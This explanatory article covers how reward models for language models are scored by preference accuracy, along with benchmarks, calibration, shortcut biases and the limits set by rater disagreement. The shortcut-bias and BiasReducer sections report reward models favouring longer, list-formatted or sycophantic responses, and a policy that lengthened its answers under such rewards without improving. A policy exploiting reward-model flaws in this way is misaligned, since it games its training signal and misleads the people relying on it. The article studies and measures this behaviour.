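# Preference accuracy as a measure of reward-model quality, and why it differs between domains

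## What a reward model is and how its accuracy is scored

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, or chooses between responses, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use reward models to train and steer language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training requires far more judgements than people could supply, so developers collect a limited number from people, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores in place of human judgement. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer directly, but general requests have no such check. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* that training on these requests still depends on a learned reward.

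The usual measure of a reward model's quality is preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labelled better.

### From comparisons to scores

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how preference data are collected. A labeller reads a prompt and, usually, two responses, then marks the better one. Some projects also allow ties or ask on a graded scale how much better the winner is. Others ask for a ranking of four or more responses, and a ranking of four yields six pairs. None of these methods requires labellers to rate a response in absolute terms. The resulting dataset consists of triples, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

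Human judgment often shapes the labels only indirectly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs and trained their reward models on the 26 million that remained after curation. Human annotators verified a small part under a strict protocol, which required them to check factual claims with a search engine and to run the code in programming answers. Earlier versions of the reward model handled the rest, along with language models that were shown similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

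To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns every response a number, and the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

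Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first response an 88% probability of being preferred, as do scores of 7 and 5. Adding a constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 7 on its own carries no information about quality.

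Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. Write $m$ for the margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

A pair with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13, a pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69, and a pair ranked in the wrong order by 2 points has a loss of 2.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ has magnitude $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 for these three pairs, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most effect on the scores during training.

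### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training, called the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with the changed policy. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, give the objective as

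$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

that is, choose the policy $\pi$ whose responses to prompts from the collection $D$ earn the highest average score. The responses here come from the policy itself and shift as it learns, whereas the responses in a test set stay fixed.

For example, one stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this late phase of training, trained the policy to maximise the score from a Skywork reward model. During that stage, the policy's score on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 83.06 to 89.05 on hard prompts and from 38.56 to 52.97 on creative writing. Its scores on separate tests of instruction following and competition mathematics changed by at most 1.3 points.

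Best-of-N selection leaves the policy alone. The policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x, y_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

The pool limits what selection can achieve. Chen and colleagues tried several selectors on fixed pools of ten responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a perfect selector would have reached 97.9%. Their reward model reached 97.8%, but the plain language model they compared it with reached 97.7%. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of programming tasks, a wide gap to the perfect selector remained.

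### Classifier and generative reward models

A classifier reward model outputs one number for each response. Developers build it by taking a trained language model and replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that returns a single value. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are classifier reward models that Liu and colleagues trained using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement, often after reasoning. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the pairwise version. The model receives a prompt and two responses, writes a critique or a check of the solution, and ends with a verdict for one of the two. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the verdict agrees with the label. A pairwise model is awkward to use as a reward because it doesn't score individual responses. In the best-of-ten test, Chen and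 colleagues had to use their generative models to compare responses in a knockout, while the Skywork classifier scored the ten responses separately.

Other generative models score responses one at a time. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses two small language models. The first reads only the prompt and writes a list of criteria, some hard rules ("under 200 words") and some graded qualities. The second checks each response against the list and can run Python code to count words or match patterns. The score is the number of hard rules satisfied plus a fraction below one for the graded qualities, so a response that satisfies more hard rules always wins. Scoring responses separately also avoids order bias, a known problem when language models compare two responses side by side.

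A policy can also serve as a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. Lambert and colleagues evaluated many such policies alongside the classifiers.

### Preference accuracy and the problem of ties

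For $n$ test pairs, with $y^c_i$ the chosen and $y^r_i$ the rejected response in pair $i$,

$$\text{preference accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y^c_i) > r(x_i, y^r_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A coin toss gives 50%. Five invented pairs show the calculation:

| Pair | Chosen score | Rejected score | Margin | Result |
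|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | correct |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.4 | wrong |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | correct |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | tie |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.8 | 1.6 | correct |

The formula counts the tie as an error, so the accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Giving the tie half credit raises it to 70%, and leaving out pair 4 gives 3 out of 4, or 75%. Replacing "higher" with "at least as high" in the formula counts the tie as correct and gives 80%. Under the original formula, a model that gave every response the same score would get 0%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

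Classifier scores run to many decimal places, so they rarely tie. Generative models that award whole points tie much more often. Liu and Wang count ties and unusable outputs as errors. In preparing their data, they had a large language model score the responses in 41,388 labelled pairs, and the chosen response scored higher in 73.2% of them. Ties made up 19.5% of the failures, or about 5% of all pairs. Excluding ties would have raised the accuracy to about 77%. Adjacent models on many leaderboards differ by about that much, so any accuracy figure for a generative model should be reported with its tie rule.

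Some tests put three rejected responses beside the chosen one. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts on which the chosen response outscores all three:

$$\text{best-of-four accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[r(x_i, y^c_i) > \max_{j=1,2,3} r(x_i, y^{r_j}_i)\Big]$$

Guessing gives 25% accuracy on best-of-four, so a score of 40% is better than chance there, though it would be worse than chance on pairs, where guessing gives 50%. There is also no fixed formula for converting one score into the other. Suppose a model has 80% pairwise accuracy against each of the three rejected responses. Its best-of-four accuracy is 80% if its errors all fall on the same prompts, but 40% if they all fall on different prompts.

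### From held-out pairs to RewardBench 2

At first, developers tested a reward model on pairs held out from its own training data, or on the validation sets of earlier projects, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's summarisation data. Lambert and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy on those validation sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed among themselves. Several newer preference datasets had no test set. Developers still use held-out accuracy while building reward models. For example, Liu and colleagues picked the best version of their reward model at each round by its accuracy on human-verified pairs.

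RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was the first public benchmark for reward models. Its makers looked for pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can verify. The four main sections hold 2,985 pairs:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets good responses against clearly weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456) includes trick pairs in which the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different prompt.
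- Safety (740) contains dangerous requests, where the chosen response is a refusal, and harmless requests with alarming words in them, where the chosen response is an answer.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs working code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions in mathematics with wrong ones.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, uses test data from older preference collections and counts half as much as each of the others, partly because its labels are noisy. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally, although code has more than twice as many pairs. The top model in the 2024 paper, a classifier named ArmoRM, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for a weighted average of 89.0. Without Prior Sets, its average would be 90.8.

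These scores are now out of date. Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench* (20 March 2024), ranked Starling-RM-34B first among more than 30 models. In the paper's later table, Starling scored 81.4 and ranked behind four newer models. In 2025 Liu and colleagues reported 96.4 for their main 8-billion-parameter model and 97.8 for an experimental version, scores so high that RewardBench can no longer distinguish the leading models. They also found that gains on RewardBench above roughly 80 did not reliably come with gains on other benchmarks.

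Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built the successor. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions that real users had put to chatbots and that nobody had released before. The older benchmark had reused prompts from well-known tests of language models, so a reward model could have met them in training. For the new one the makers checked for overlap with twenty such tests and found none. Most prompts come with one chosen and three rejected responses, and the way of establishing which is which varies by domain:

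| Domain | Prompts | How the makers established the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | two language models had to agree on each response's accuracy |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | a program checked constraints such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | majority vote among answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | rejected responses answer a subtly altered prompt |
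| Ties | 102 | manual verification |

The Ties domain is scored differently from the others. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. Part of the credit depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. For example, "red" should not beat "green" by more than either beats a wrong answer. The headline figure is the plain average of the six domain scores, so it is not quite a best-of-four accuracy, and each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

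Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark than on the old one. Malik and colleagues also report that the new scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N selection, but that their correlation with training results is less simple.

### Where the leading models stand

| Reward model | Kind | RewardBench 2 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (experimental) | classifier | 86.5 | Liu and colleagues |
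| Skill-RM with extra material for each test item | generative | 86.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skill-RM | generative | 85.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 84.1 | Malik and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted as a judge | generative | 81.1 | Chen and colleagues |

The highest figure dates from 2025, and Chen and colleagues' June 2026 comparison did not exceed it. Their 86.0 also relied on help that the standard test does not provide, such as reference answers and the output of checking programs. The table does not rank every existing model. The closed models in these two comparisons are old, such as GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear how well the strongest language models of autumn 2026 would do as judges. Some papers also run a different version of the test under the same name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain,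 which reduces the set to 1,763 prompts, and reserves 500 of those for development.

Many reward models in use score far lower. One experiment in *PoEM* (2026), a study of how to predict the results of reinforcement learning, used the Skywork model that scored 84.1 as the target reward, along with policies trained on nine reward models from other groups. Four of the nine have RewardBench 2 scores, which range from 26, barely better than guessing, to 58.

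The Skywork model's 84.1 is an average of very unequal scores, including 98.4 on Focus, 96.7 on Safety, 77.6 on Math and 66.3 on precise instruction following. Its accuracy can be much lower outside the benchmark. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the same model, without further training, on 291 pairs of responses in which people had judged whether a chatbot made good use of what it remembered about them. The model scored each response given the question and the stored memories, and the response with the higher score counted as its choice. It agreed with the annotators on 52.9% of the pairs. Always picking the response written without the memories would have given 55.0%, but the difference is well within sampling error for so few pairs. The annotators preferred the response that used the memories in 45.0% of pairs, while the model scored it higher in 81.1%. When the memories were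 deleted from the model's input, it scored that response higher in 19.6% of pairs, and its accuracy rose to 58.8%.

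## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Preference accuracy depends only on which response in each pair has the higher score. Multiplying every score by ten, or applying any other strictly increasing function $f$, leaves it unchanged, because

$$r(x,y^c) > r(x,y^r) \iff f\big(r(x,y^c)\big) > f\big(r(x,y^r)\big)$$

Applying an increasing function to a reward model's scores leaves its accuracy unchanged, and the function can differ between prompts because accuracy never compares scores across prompts. An accuracy of 80% therefore does not show how large the gaps between scores are, how well they match the strength of people's preferences, or how much harm would come from the 20% of pairs the model ranks wrongly. It also does not show why the model scored the chosen responses higher.

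### Errors of unequal cost

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, with true quality 4, 3, 2 and 1. Reward model A ranks them 4, 1, 2, 3 from highest score to lowest, and reward model B ranks them 1, 4, 3, 2.

| Pair, by true quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | correct | correct |
| 4 and 2 | correct | correct |
| 4 and 1 | correct | wrong |
| 3 and 2 | wrong | correct |
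| 3 and 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 and 1 | wrong | wrong |

Both models get three of the six pairs right, which is what guessing would achieve. In best-of-four selection, however, A always returns the best response and B always returns the worst. B's errors are also larger: they lose 3, 2 and 1 points of quality, while A's lose 1, 2 and 1.

Best-of-four accuracy separates the two models, with A at 100% and B at 0%. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, reports this kind of measure alongside pairwise accuracy and describes it as stricter. However, it can't distinguish A from a model that ranks all four responses perfectly, which would also score 100%. *RMGAP* also measures whether a model's ranking stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased. A model can pick the best response and still rank the responses differently when the prompt is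 reworded.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. If a test compares only the best response with each of the others, A gets three out of three and B gets two out of three. A's accuracy has risen from 50% to 100% without any change in its scores.

High accuracy doesn't rule out serious errors either. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are dangerous, and a reward model ranks all responses correctly except the dangerous ones, which it scores highest. In randomly drawn pairs, it is wrong only when exactly one response is dangerous, so its accuracy is 98%. But best-of-16 selection would return a dangerous response on about 15% of prompts, and best-of-100 on about 63%. More generally, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a low rate of wrongly ordered pairs does not guarantee a small loss in average true quality.

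### Margins and calibration

When labellers also grade the winner as, say, "slightly better" or "significantly better", accuracy gives a model no credit for matching the grade. To use these grades, a developer has to decide what margin each one should correspond to, and a margin of 2 may mean different things in different reward models. For Llama 2, a 2023 language model, Meta tried setting target margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 by hand for four grades. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead let training find the thresholds that divide margins into grades. On held-out data, their models predicted the labeller's grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

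Without graded labels, developers can still check margins against how often people agree with them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of $m$ implies that people prefer the higher-scoring response with probability $\sigma(m)$. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match what people do, so that people agree with it in about 80% of the pairs to which it assigns 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the $n$ predictions into bins by their probability, and in each bin $B_k$ compares the average probability with the share of correct predictions:

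$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_k) - \text{average probability}(B_k)\big|$$

A model with 80% accuracy that gives every pair a margin of 1.39 in one direction or the other has zero calibration error, since $\sigma(1.39) = 0.80$. Multiplying all its scores by three leaves its accuracy at 80% but increases the margins to 4.16, the implied probability to 98.5%, and the calibration error to 18.5 percentage points.

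If every test pair lists the chosen response first, the first response is always the correct answer, so there is no varying frequency to compare with the model's predicted probabilities. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore includes each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in calibration. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture of preference datasets. One version used ordinary training, and the other adjusted the weight of each dataset during training. Their accuracies were 72.40% and 72.32%, but the ordinary version's calibration error was 0.0284, about twice the other's 0.0143. The researchers then had each reward model pick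 the best of four responses from a small language model and trained that language model on the picks. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the results from the better-calibrated version won 45% of the time and those from the ordinary version won 32%, with the rest tied.

Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that calibration itself improves the trained model. But picking the best of four uses only the order of the scores. Dividing all the ordinary version's scores by a positive constant could have changed its calibration error without changing any of the picks. The better results must therefore come from a different ordering of the responses, or from chance. Lower calibration error may have been a sign of better ordering that the accuracy test missed, but it can't have caused the better results.

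Accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench. Across the three, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% to 90.9%, while calibration error fell from 26.7% to 10.6% to 5.2%. These errors come from sorting responses into bad, normal and good, so they are not comparable with those of Zeng and colleagues, which come from predicting which of two responses people prefer.

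Margins are useful even to a developer who cares only about ranking pairs correctly. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots. About half of the test pairs had a margin of at least 0.2, and accuracy on those pairs was 87%. A developer could trust the model on such pairs and send the rest to human labellers, which the overall accuracy figure alone would not make possible because it doesn't identify the more reliable pairs.

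A calibrated margin gives only the probability that people prefer one response to another, and both may be bad. Turning a single score into a probability that the response is correct requires people to judge responses in absolute terms, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that these judgements are harder to collect and more subjective than comparisons. The conversion also goes out of date during reinforcement learning, because the distribution of scores shifts as the policy's responses change.

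### Correct verdicts from shortcuts

A reward model can also be right for a poor reason. A generative model may reach the correct verdict through faulty reasoning, and a classifier may respond to a feature, such as length, that merely tends to accompany good responses. Thorough answers are often long, so a model that always prefers the longer response will get many pairs right.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found cues of this kind in the Skywork preference collection, a widely used training dataset. In the 2,500 pairs examined, when only one response used a list or similar structure, the labellers had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. A program that always chose the structured response would therefore have had 65.5% accuracy on those pairs. The corresponding figure for technical jargon was 54.4%.

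To measure how much reward models depend on such cues, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting were present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better.

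They report two figures for each feature. Write $\Delta s_i$ for the score of the exaggerated version minus the score of the plain version in pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority preferred the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|$$

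"Miscalibration" here means disagreement with the human majority, not poor calibration of probabilities. Apart from ties, it equals 100% minus the accuracy on these pairs.

Across the five features, four reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, disagreement was above 50%, which is worse than chance. The models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked it too, so disagreement on this feature was only about 15%. For sycophancy, the models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so they disagreed with people in roughly 40% of cases.

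The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected response had one of these features added. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model skew and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, while disagreement rose by about four or five points for structure and sycophancy. The models' average RewardBench scores barely changed, so a developer watching only that benchmark would have seen no reason to prefer the corrected models. The test was small, however, and used only single questions in English.

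Some cues are harder to classify as shortcuts. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an older open reward model whose scores ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features each response had, then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81. Before the model was trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data that the study examined, harmlessness had lowered the score by 0.85 and eloquence had raised it by 1.40, so the training moved the scores towards the intended value and away from style. The same training raised agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. That increase is a net figure, because the model became right on 26% of the pairs but wrong on another 8% that it had previously got right. The model also made more errors when the responses were rewritten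 in a more positive tone.

### Tests where style and preference conflict

Another way to expose a shortcut is to test only on pairs where it gives the wrong answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *BIASREDUCER* with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They kept pairs in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favoured the longer response would score 0% on these 1,000 pairs.

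Five public reward models averaged 32.8% accuracy. The lowest, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 20.3%, and a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 22.9%. Only InternLM2-7B reached 50%. In the hard part of RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, the preferred responses are plainer than the rejected ones. The same five models averaged 84.7% there on safety questions but 26.1% on general chat.

These figures don't estimate how often the models are wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the Arena pairs for their difficulty. The selection probably also raised the share of wrong labels, because a pair qualified if the longer response was better but a user carelessly voted for the shorter one. A fuller assessment would also report accuracy on the pairs where the longer response won.

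BiasReducer, the method that the paper introduces, tries to correct the models without retraining them. The final layer of a classifier reward model computes the score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the response, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. For each of seven features, including length, formatting and confident tone, the method finds a direction $C$ in which the representation tends to move as the feature increases. It then removes some or all of that direction from the weights:

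$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

At $\lambda = 1$, movement along $C$ no longer affects the score. The researchers used ordinary preference data to choose the $\lambda$ that changed the scores most while keeping any loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. On a new dataset, the method selects which features to correct from the responses and their scores, without using the labels.

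The edits raised average accuracy on the Arena pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%, with smaller gains on hard RM-Bench (52.5% to 60.8%) and on JudgeBiasBench, a third test of superficial biases (67.0% to 73.9%). A model can therefore gain 18 points on pairs where style is misleading while its accuracy on ordinary pairs stays nearly the same. Part of that gain comes from the test's design, because the longer response is always wrong and any edit that weakens a preference for length will help.

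The effect on trained policies is better evidence that the edits are useful. Liu, Miao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small language models on rewards from the original and the edited RM-Mistral-7B, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the responses from 1 to 10. With the original rewards, Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 to 331 words, while its quality rating barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29. With the edited rewards, the average was 285 words and the rating was 4.53. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edited rewards shortened the responses from 318 to 291 words, with no real difference in quality.

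### When preference itself is a poor guide

Tests of preference accuracy treat the human choice as the right answer. A reward model could therefore predict every choice correctly and still measure quality poorly, if people choose for reasons that have little to do with quality.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, looked for this problem in medicine. They analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries, covering answers from 13 language models to questions in 76 specialties. The clinicians picked the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy (here meaning factual correctness and agreement with clinical guidelines). The study counts a rating of −1 or below as a clinically meaningful failure. Preference strength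 in the table is each model's Bradley-Terry score across all the comparisons, so a higher number means that clinicians chose its answers more often. These are five of the models:

| Model | Preference strength | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
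| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model had one of the highest rates of harmlessness failures, while Llama 3.3 had low failure rates and ranked near the bottom. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the models directly, because clinicians did not rate every model on the same tasks. Different specialties chose different models, and models that accept images more often received difficult image-based cases. Answers about heart traces (ECGs) failed on accuracy 86.9% of the time. GPT-4o's high failure rate partly reflects these harder questions, which GPT-OSS did not answer.

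Comparisons between two answers to the same question avoid most of this difficulty. For 5,168 of them, the study had both a clinician's choice and the same clinician's ratings. The chosen answer was rated worse on harmlessness in only 4.0% of cases and worse on accuracy in 2.1%. Equal ratings were much more common, so the chosen answer was rated no higher on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases and no higher on accuracy in 39.0%. In 19.8%, it had no advantage on any of the safety-related criteria.

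The researchers also tested what best predicted the clinicians' choices. A statistical model using only the harmlessness and accuracy ratings had a fit of 0.551, where 0 means no better than guessing. One using length, clarity and completeness had a fit of 0.588, and one using all the features had a fit of 0.731. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the choices than safety does. But the difference is small, and completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can hurt a patient. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since their separate fits add up to far more than the combined one.

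The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Clinicians seldom preferred the answer they rated less safe, but their preferences often contained no information about safety. A reward model that correctly predicted all 5,168 choices would have 100% preference accuracy but would still score the more harmful answer higher in about one pair in 25. Developers who care about safety need to collect separate ratings of it.

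### The case for using accuracy anyway

Preference accuracy remains the standard measure partly because it takes little compute. A test needs only labelled pairs and the reward model's scores or verdicts for them, whereas testing a reward model by its effect on a policy means training the policy. Researchers can therefore compare dozens of candidates, or check a reward model after each change in its data. The figure is also easy to interpret, because it is the share of labels that the model matched.

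Accuracy does not depend on the scale of the scores, which is often an advantage as well. One classifier's scores may run from −8 to 6, a generative model may give marks out of ten, and a policy trained with DPO produces logarithms of probability ratios. Accuracy can be used to compare all three. Squared error, the average squared distance between a model's scores and the true values, would penalise a model for using different units. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. They also question whether a true numerical score exists when the only evidence for it is comparisons.

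Best-of-N selection uses only the order of a reward model's scores. Sriraman and Block prove that if the model makes few ordering errors, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to the best that any selection method could do, as measured by how often the selected response beats a typical one from the same policy. The result doesn't cover how much better the selected response is. The error rate must also be low on pairs of responses from the policy itself, whereas benchmark pairs usually come from other models. And $N$ must not be too large, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the reward model wrongly scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so it can also depend on how widely they vary.

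## How disagreement between people limits accuracy

When two people compare the same responses and choose differently, no reward model can match both choices. Disagreement therefore limits the accuracy we can expect from any model, and the limit is lower on questions where people disagree more. An accuracy of 70% is poor if nearly everyone agrees on the answers, but it may be close to the best possible if the questions divide people.

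### The accuracy ceiling

Take two responses to one prompt, and let $p$ be the share of raters who would choose response 1. Suppose the test label is the vote of one rater picked at random. A reward model that scores response 1 higher matches the label with probability $p$, and a model that scores response 2 higher matches it with probability $1-p$. The model doesn't know who cast the vote, so the best it can do is side with the majority. Choosing at random between the two responses can't do better, because its chance of a match lies between $p$ and $1-p$. Over $n$ pairs with shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the highest accuracy that any model can expect is

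$$\text{accuracy ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1-p_i)$$

A model can still exceed the ceiling by luck. On 1,000 pairs with $p = 0.7$, a model that always sides with the majority would score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a score of 72% would not be surprising.

Preference accuracy can usually be high on commonsense questions because most people agree on the answer. If 95% of people say a wet phone should not go in the oven, a reward model that scores that answer higher should match about 95% of individual votes. The other 5% of people may have misread the question or clicked the wrong button.

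Now suppose that 70% of people prefer a short answer to a longer one. With one vote per pair, the ceiling is 70%. If the label is instead the majority vote of three independent raters, the short answer wins when all three choose it or when exactly two do:

$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers and 30% prefer the longer one. Measured against the vote of one randomly chosen rater, a reward model's highest possible expected accuracy on this pair is 70%. Measured against the majority vote of three raters, that ceiling rises to 78.4%, and with five raters it rises to 83.7%, even though people's preferences are the same. An accuracy measured against majority votes is therefore not comparable with one measured against single votes, even on the same pairs.

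Finally, suppose the raters come from two groups of equal size. In one group 90% prefer response 1, and in the other 90% prefer response 2. Across both groups the share is

$$p = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

so a model that doesn't know the rater's group can't expect to beat a coin toss. A model that knows the group can choose that group's favourite and reach 90%.

| Pair | One random vote | Majority of three |
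|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, $p = 0.95$ | 95% | 99.3% |
| Short or long answer, $p = 0.7$ | 70% | 78.4% |
| Two opposed groups, rater's group unknown | 50% | 50% |
| Two opposed groups, rater's group known | 90% | 97.2% |

Adding raters raises the accuracy ceiling in every row except the one where the group is unknown. In that row, a majority of raters drawn from the whole population is equally likely to favour either response, whether there are three raters or 301. A model that always scores response 1 higher is right 50% of the time on average, but it is right for 90% of one group and only 10% of the other.

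### Noisy judgement and missing information

The examples show two reasons why a ceiling can be below 100%. Judgements can be noisy because people misread, get tired or change their minds between two responses they like about equally. The model can also lack information about whose preference it has to predict, even when each person's preference is stable.

Write $c$ for some fact about the rater or the situation, and $p_c$ for the share who prefer response 1 when $c$ holds. Then

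$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\max(p_c,\, 1-p_c)\big] \;\geq\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}_c[p_c],\; 1-\mathbb{E}_c[p_c]\big)$$

The left side is the ceiling for a model that receives $c$ as an input, and the right side is the ceiling without it. Adding $c$ can't lower the ceiling, because the model's predictions don't have to depend on it. In the example of the two groups, the left side is 90% and the right side is 50%.

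A vote count alone doesn't show which cause produced the disagreement. A 70% share could mean that everyone picks the short answer seven times out of ten, or that 70% of people always pick it and 30% never do. Knowing who the rater is wouldn't help a model in the first case, but would raise the ceiling to 100% in the second. Asking the same people twice would distinguish these cases. If the split is pure noise, a person repeats the earlier choice only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while a person with a fixed preference always repeats it.

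Zeng and colleagues point out that the answer a person wants can depend on the situation, so a record of the situation might explain some changes of mind that look like noise. They also trained a separate reward model on each of several preference datasets and found that training on one could lower accuracy on others. Training on harmlessness labels shifted the scores in a different direction from training on the other datasets. The datasets differ in their tasks and in what the labellers had to look for, so the result doesn't isolate differences between people, but it does show that a reward model may also need information about the purpose of the labels.

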